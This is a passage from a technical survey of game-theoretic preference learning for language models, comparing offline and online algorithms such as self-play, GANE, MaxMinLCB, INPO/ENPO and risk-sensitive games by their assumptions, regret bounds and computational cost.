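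A second algorithm replaces the equilibrium oracle with self-play. Both players start from the reference model and update by ordinary mirror descent against each other's current policy. The final policies after T rounds satisfy the same bound plus a term of order 1/(τ√T), which is 24/(τ√(T + 1)) with the constants from the proof. At τ = 0.1, bringing this term below 0.01 takes about 580 million rounds. The updates have explicit formulas, but each one requires a sum over all responses, so an implementation with a language model can only approximate them.

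*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to m players whose payoffs need not add up to a constant. Chen and Zhang object that C_uni is circular, because one must know the equilibrium to check whether the data cover it. They instead require the data to cover one player deviating while all others follow the reference policy, which the designer knows.

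Their first algorithm, GANE, fits the payoffs and calls an oracle for the exact Nash equilibrium. Its gap is of order

m · e^(m/τ) · C_ref · log(|𝒬|/δ) / (τ · n),

where 𝒬 is the class of payoff functions and C_ref is the new coverage coefficient. The exponential factor bounds how far the equilibrium can move from the reference. For two players it is about 7 at τ = 1 and 485 million at τ = 0.1. C_ref is also at least the number of actions, because it is a ratio of probabilities and a deviating player may choose any action. With whole responses as actions, a language model has far too many for this bound to be useful.

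Computing a Nash equilibrium with general payoffs is believed to be intractable. The second algorithm, GAMD, therefore approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over the players' actions from which no player gains by deviating before seeing its assigned action. Each player updates its policy separately, and the algorithm returns the mixture over all T rounds. Because the players' actions in this mixture are correlated, the first-order errors no longer cancel, and the error is of order 1/√n + 1/T.

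All these offline results assume that the function class contains the true payoffs. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang et al., 2026) reports that earlier KL-regularised analyses with a single learner also made this assumption.

### Borrowing algorithms from ordinary reinforcement learning

An online learner can request the comparisons it lacks. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that existing RL algorithms can often be used for this kind of learning. If a reward function explains the preferences, an interface supplies the algorithm with rewards. The interface keeps the set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. It requests new comparisons between a trajectory and a fixed one only when these functions assign different rewards to the first trajectory. The algorithm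 must tolerate small errors in the rewards.

For general preferences, the reduction leads to a two-player Markov game, which is a game played in an environment with states. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment, and the comparison of their two trajectories determines the payoff. A policy may use only its own player's history, so that neither player can react to the other as a Stackelberg follower does. When preferences depend only on the final state, the problem reduces further to single-player learning with rewards that change between episodes. Whether the resulting method can be run depends on the algorithm the reduction calls.

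*Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) uses a game to choose which pair of actions to compare. Its rule, MaxMinLCB, first discards actions that some other action almost certainly beats. From the rest, a leader picks the action whose lowest plausible win rate is highest, and a follower picks the opponent that gives this lowest rate.

In the example above, the rule would discard C, because A beats it at least 57% of the time. It would then choose A as the leader and B as the follower, requesting the comparison that the data lack. With the same intervals, a pessimistic offline method would choose C. The actual method assumes an underlying utility function, so comparisons with C would also narrow the interval between A and B. Regret grows as √T times a factor for the complexity of the utility function. The rule is feasible for a modest set of actions, but searching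 over all pairs of long texts is not.

### Regret with bilinear preferences

In online preference games, regret is the sum of the gaps of the policies played over T rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap goes to zero.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume that each response has a known list φ of d features and that

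P(y ≻ y′) = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. This ensures that the two win rates add up to 1. Two features are enough for the 70% cycle: place A, B and C at angles of 120 degrees on a circle and let the log-odds be 0.98 times the sine of the angle between two responses. With the features (r(y), 1), the same model reproduces Bradley-Terry preferences.

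Lee and colleagues prove that the gap of the fitted game's equilibrium is at most quadratic in the error of Θ for any strongly convex penalty. This covers the χ² penalty used by χPO as well as KL. Without strong convexity, their bound is linear in the error.

Their simplest algorithm, greedy sampling, plays the equilibrium of the current fit against responses from a fixed exploration policy. Leaving out constants, its regret is at most the smaller of

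d⁴ · (log T)² / (τ · C_min) and d² · √(T/C_min) · log T.

C_min measures how well the exploration policy covers the least common direction in feature space. It is at most 1/d, so the first bound grows at least as d⁵. Explore-then-commit instead gathers all its exploratory data first and then keeps one policy. If Θ has rank at most 2r, the regret of explore-then-commit is of order √(rT/τ)/C_min² or r^(1/3) · T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3). This regret has no explicit powers of d but grows faster with T.

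Regret here includes only the greedy player's gap. The exploratory responses do not add to it, although users of a deployed system would see them too. Fitting Θ is a convex problem, but both algorithms also need an oracle that computes the equilibrium.

### Exploration for iterative Nash methods

Methods for language models usually avoid the equilibrium oracle. Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) samples responses from the current policy, collects preferences between them, and trains the next policy with a pairwise loss that imitates a mirror-descent step. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this procedure can fail to explore.

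Suppose that one response beats all others but has probability e^(−1/(4τ)) under the reference model. A competing policy that always gives this response incurs a KL penalty of τ · 1/(4τ) = 1/4, so it still scores about 3/4 against the reference after the penalty. At τ = 0.01, however, the response has a probability of about 1 in 72 billion, so a policy that samples from itself will probably never produce it. Proposition 3.2 of the paper gives a problem on which INPO's gap stays above a constant for roughly the first 900 million samples, with 95% probability at this τ.

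ENPO, the algorithm that Nan and colleagues propose, adds deliberate exploration. Each round has three steps.

1. Pair responses from an earlier policy with responses from an explorer policy, and estimate how often each response collected so far beats the current policy.
2. Train the next policy on these estimates, with an added imitation term on the current policy's own responses. This term keeps the update small.
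3. Choose a new explorer that produces responses on which the new policy and some alternative policy differ most, relative to how much they differ on the pairs collected so far.

The regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, and it depends polynomially instead of exponentially on 1/τ. ENPO needs neither a max-min oracle nor a separate preference model, but step 3 requires a search over pairs of policies that nobody can carry out exactly for a language model. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the exact mirror-descent update of nearly every policy in it, which is a circular condition like SPAC's.

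The result is much weaker when measured in comparisons instead of rounds. Round t uses about t³ comparisons, because the algorithm compares every stored response with t new ones, so 100 rounds take about 26 million comparisons. The average gap falls as 1/√T while the total number of comparisons grows as T⁴, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many comparisons.

Stronger oracles give lower regret. The online method of Ye and colleagues combines the equilibrium of a fitted preference model with a second policy that seeks out uncertain comparisons, and its regret grows as √T. BENPO, a variant of ENPO, instead searches for the most uncertain response to each prompt. Its regret is of order

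d_P · log(T|𝒫|/δ) / τ,

where 𝒫 is the class of preference functions and d_P measures how long new comparisons can keep contradicting the fit. The logarithmic rate again comes from the curvature of the KL penalty. Nan and colleagues state that every known algorithm with logarithmic regret relies on a max-min oracle. They also attribute an exponential dependence on 1/τ to the bound of Lee and colleagues, but the printed theorem has no such factor. Lee and colleagues avoid it by assuming an exploration policy with good coverage, which ENPO has to find.

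#### What was run on a language model

DENPO, the practical version, replaces the search for an explorer with a surrogate that takes little compute. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations, each with 20,000 prompts. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o mini as the judge, averaged over three training runs.

| Step size relative to the default | KL weight τ | INPO | DENPO |
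|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 58.3% |

The starting model scored 34.8%. At the default setting, INPO is slightly ahead on this measure and on the three others in the paper. DENPO does better with larger steps, where INPO drops below the starting model. This is good evidence that DENPO trains more stably, but weaker evidence for exploration, because the imitation term alone could explain the stability.

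A reward model supplied the training comparisons, so the test did not involve cyclic preferences. The theory is also little help in understanding these runs. At τ = 0.0025, INPO would need more than 10⁴¹ samples to solve the hard problem behind the lower bound, yet it improved the model by 19 percentage points. ENPO's upper bound at the same τ exceeds 27 million times √T, which is uninformative for three rounds.

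### Games that account for risk

In the methods so far, uncertainty comes from a lack of data. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* addresses variation that remains even when the win rates are known. Suppose response X beats every opposing response 60% of the time, while Y beats three quarters of them 75% of the time and the rest 15% of the time. Both average 60%, so they are equivalent in the ordinary preference game.

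A risk-sensitive game replaces the average with a risk measure, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst outcomes. Over the worst quarter, X scores 60% and Y scores 15%. With τ = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the best reply to these opponents gives X about 90 times as often as Y. The same approach can work across prompts or groups of annotators, where it would penalize a response that one group strongly dislikes.

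The payoffs of the two players then no longer add up to a constant in the usual sense. But if adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure, the game keeps a symmetric equilibrium, and one policy can still learn by playing itself. The latest policy converges geometrically if the distortion from the risk measure is less than half the KL weight, so strong aversion to risk requires a strong pull towards the reference model. (As printed, the paper's definition also requires the measure to fall when outcomes improve, which contradicts the property about constants. The proof that the payoffs keep their constant-sum form uses only the latter.)

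Estimating a risk measure from m sampled opponents introduces a bias of order 1/m that further training doesn't remove. The paper adds a second, faster-learning player that estimates this bias and subtracts it. In a simulated game with m = 15, this lowered the final squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The paper also states an offline bound of order 1/n, with constants that grow with risk sensitivity. In its language-model experiments, safety win rates improved without a statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

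### Assumptions, bounds and computation

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except where the rate itself is logarithmic. Bounds for games with a KL penalty are on the penalised gap unless otherwise stated.

| Method | Setting | Main assumption | Bound | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism, Ye and colleagues | Offline | Unilateral coverage | 1/√n | Max-min oracle |
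| Least squares, Zhang and colleagues | Offline | Unilateral coverage | (1/τ + 1/τ³) · C_uni/n | Equilibrium oracle |
| Self-play, Zhang and colleagues | Offline | Unilateral coverage | The same plus 1/(τ√T) | Explicit updates; runs on a list of responses |
| GANE, Chen and Zhang | Offline, m players | Coverage of deviations from the reference | m · e^(m/τ) · C_ref/(τn) | Exact Nash oracle, intractable in general |
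| GAMD, Chen and Zhang | Offline, m players | Coverage of deviations from the reference | 1/√n + 1/T, for a coarse correlated equilibrium | Explicit updates; runs on a list of actions |
| Reduction, Wang, Liu and Jin | Online, many steps | Depends on the algorithm called | That of the algorithm called | Depends on the algorithm called |
| MaxMinLCB, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause | Online, one step | A smooth utility explains preferences | Regret √T times a complexity factor | Search over pairs; runs on modest action sets |
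| Optimistic method, Ye and colleagues | Online | Preference class contains P | Regret √T | Max-min oracle and a search for an explorer |
| Greedy sampling, Lee and colleagues | Online, any strongly convex penalty | Bilinear preferences; good exploration policy | Regret d⁴(log T)²/(τC_min) or d²√(T/C_min) | Convex fit and equilibrium oracle |
| Explore-then-commit, Lee and colleagues | Online, any strongly convex penalty | The same, with rank at most 2r | Regret √(rT/τ)/C_min² or r^(1/3)T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3) | Convex fit and equilibrium oracle |
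| ENPO, Nan and colleagues | Online | Policy class contains the mirror-descent updates | Regret √T, polynomial in 1/τ | Intractable explorer step; about t³ comparisons in round t |
| BENPO, Nan and colleagues | Online | Preference class contains P | Regret d_P · log T/τ | Max-min oracle and a search over responses |
| DENPO, Nan and colleagues | Online | None stated | None | Runs on a language model |
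| Risk-sensitive self-play, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* | Known or sampled win rates | Risk distortion below τ/2 | Geometric convergence, up to sampling error | Gradient steps on one policy |
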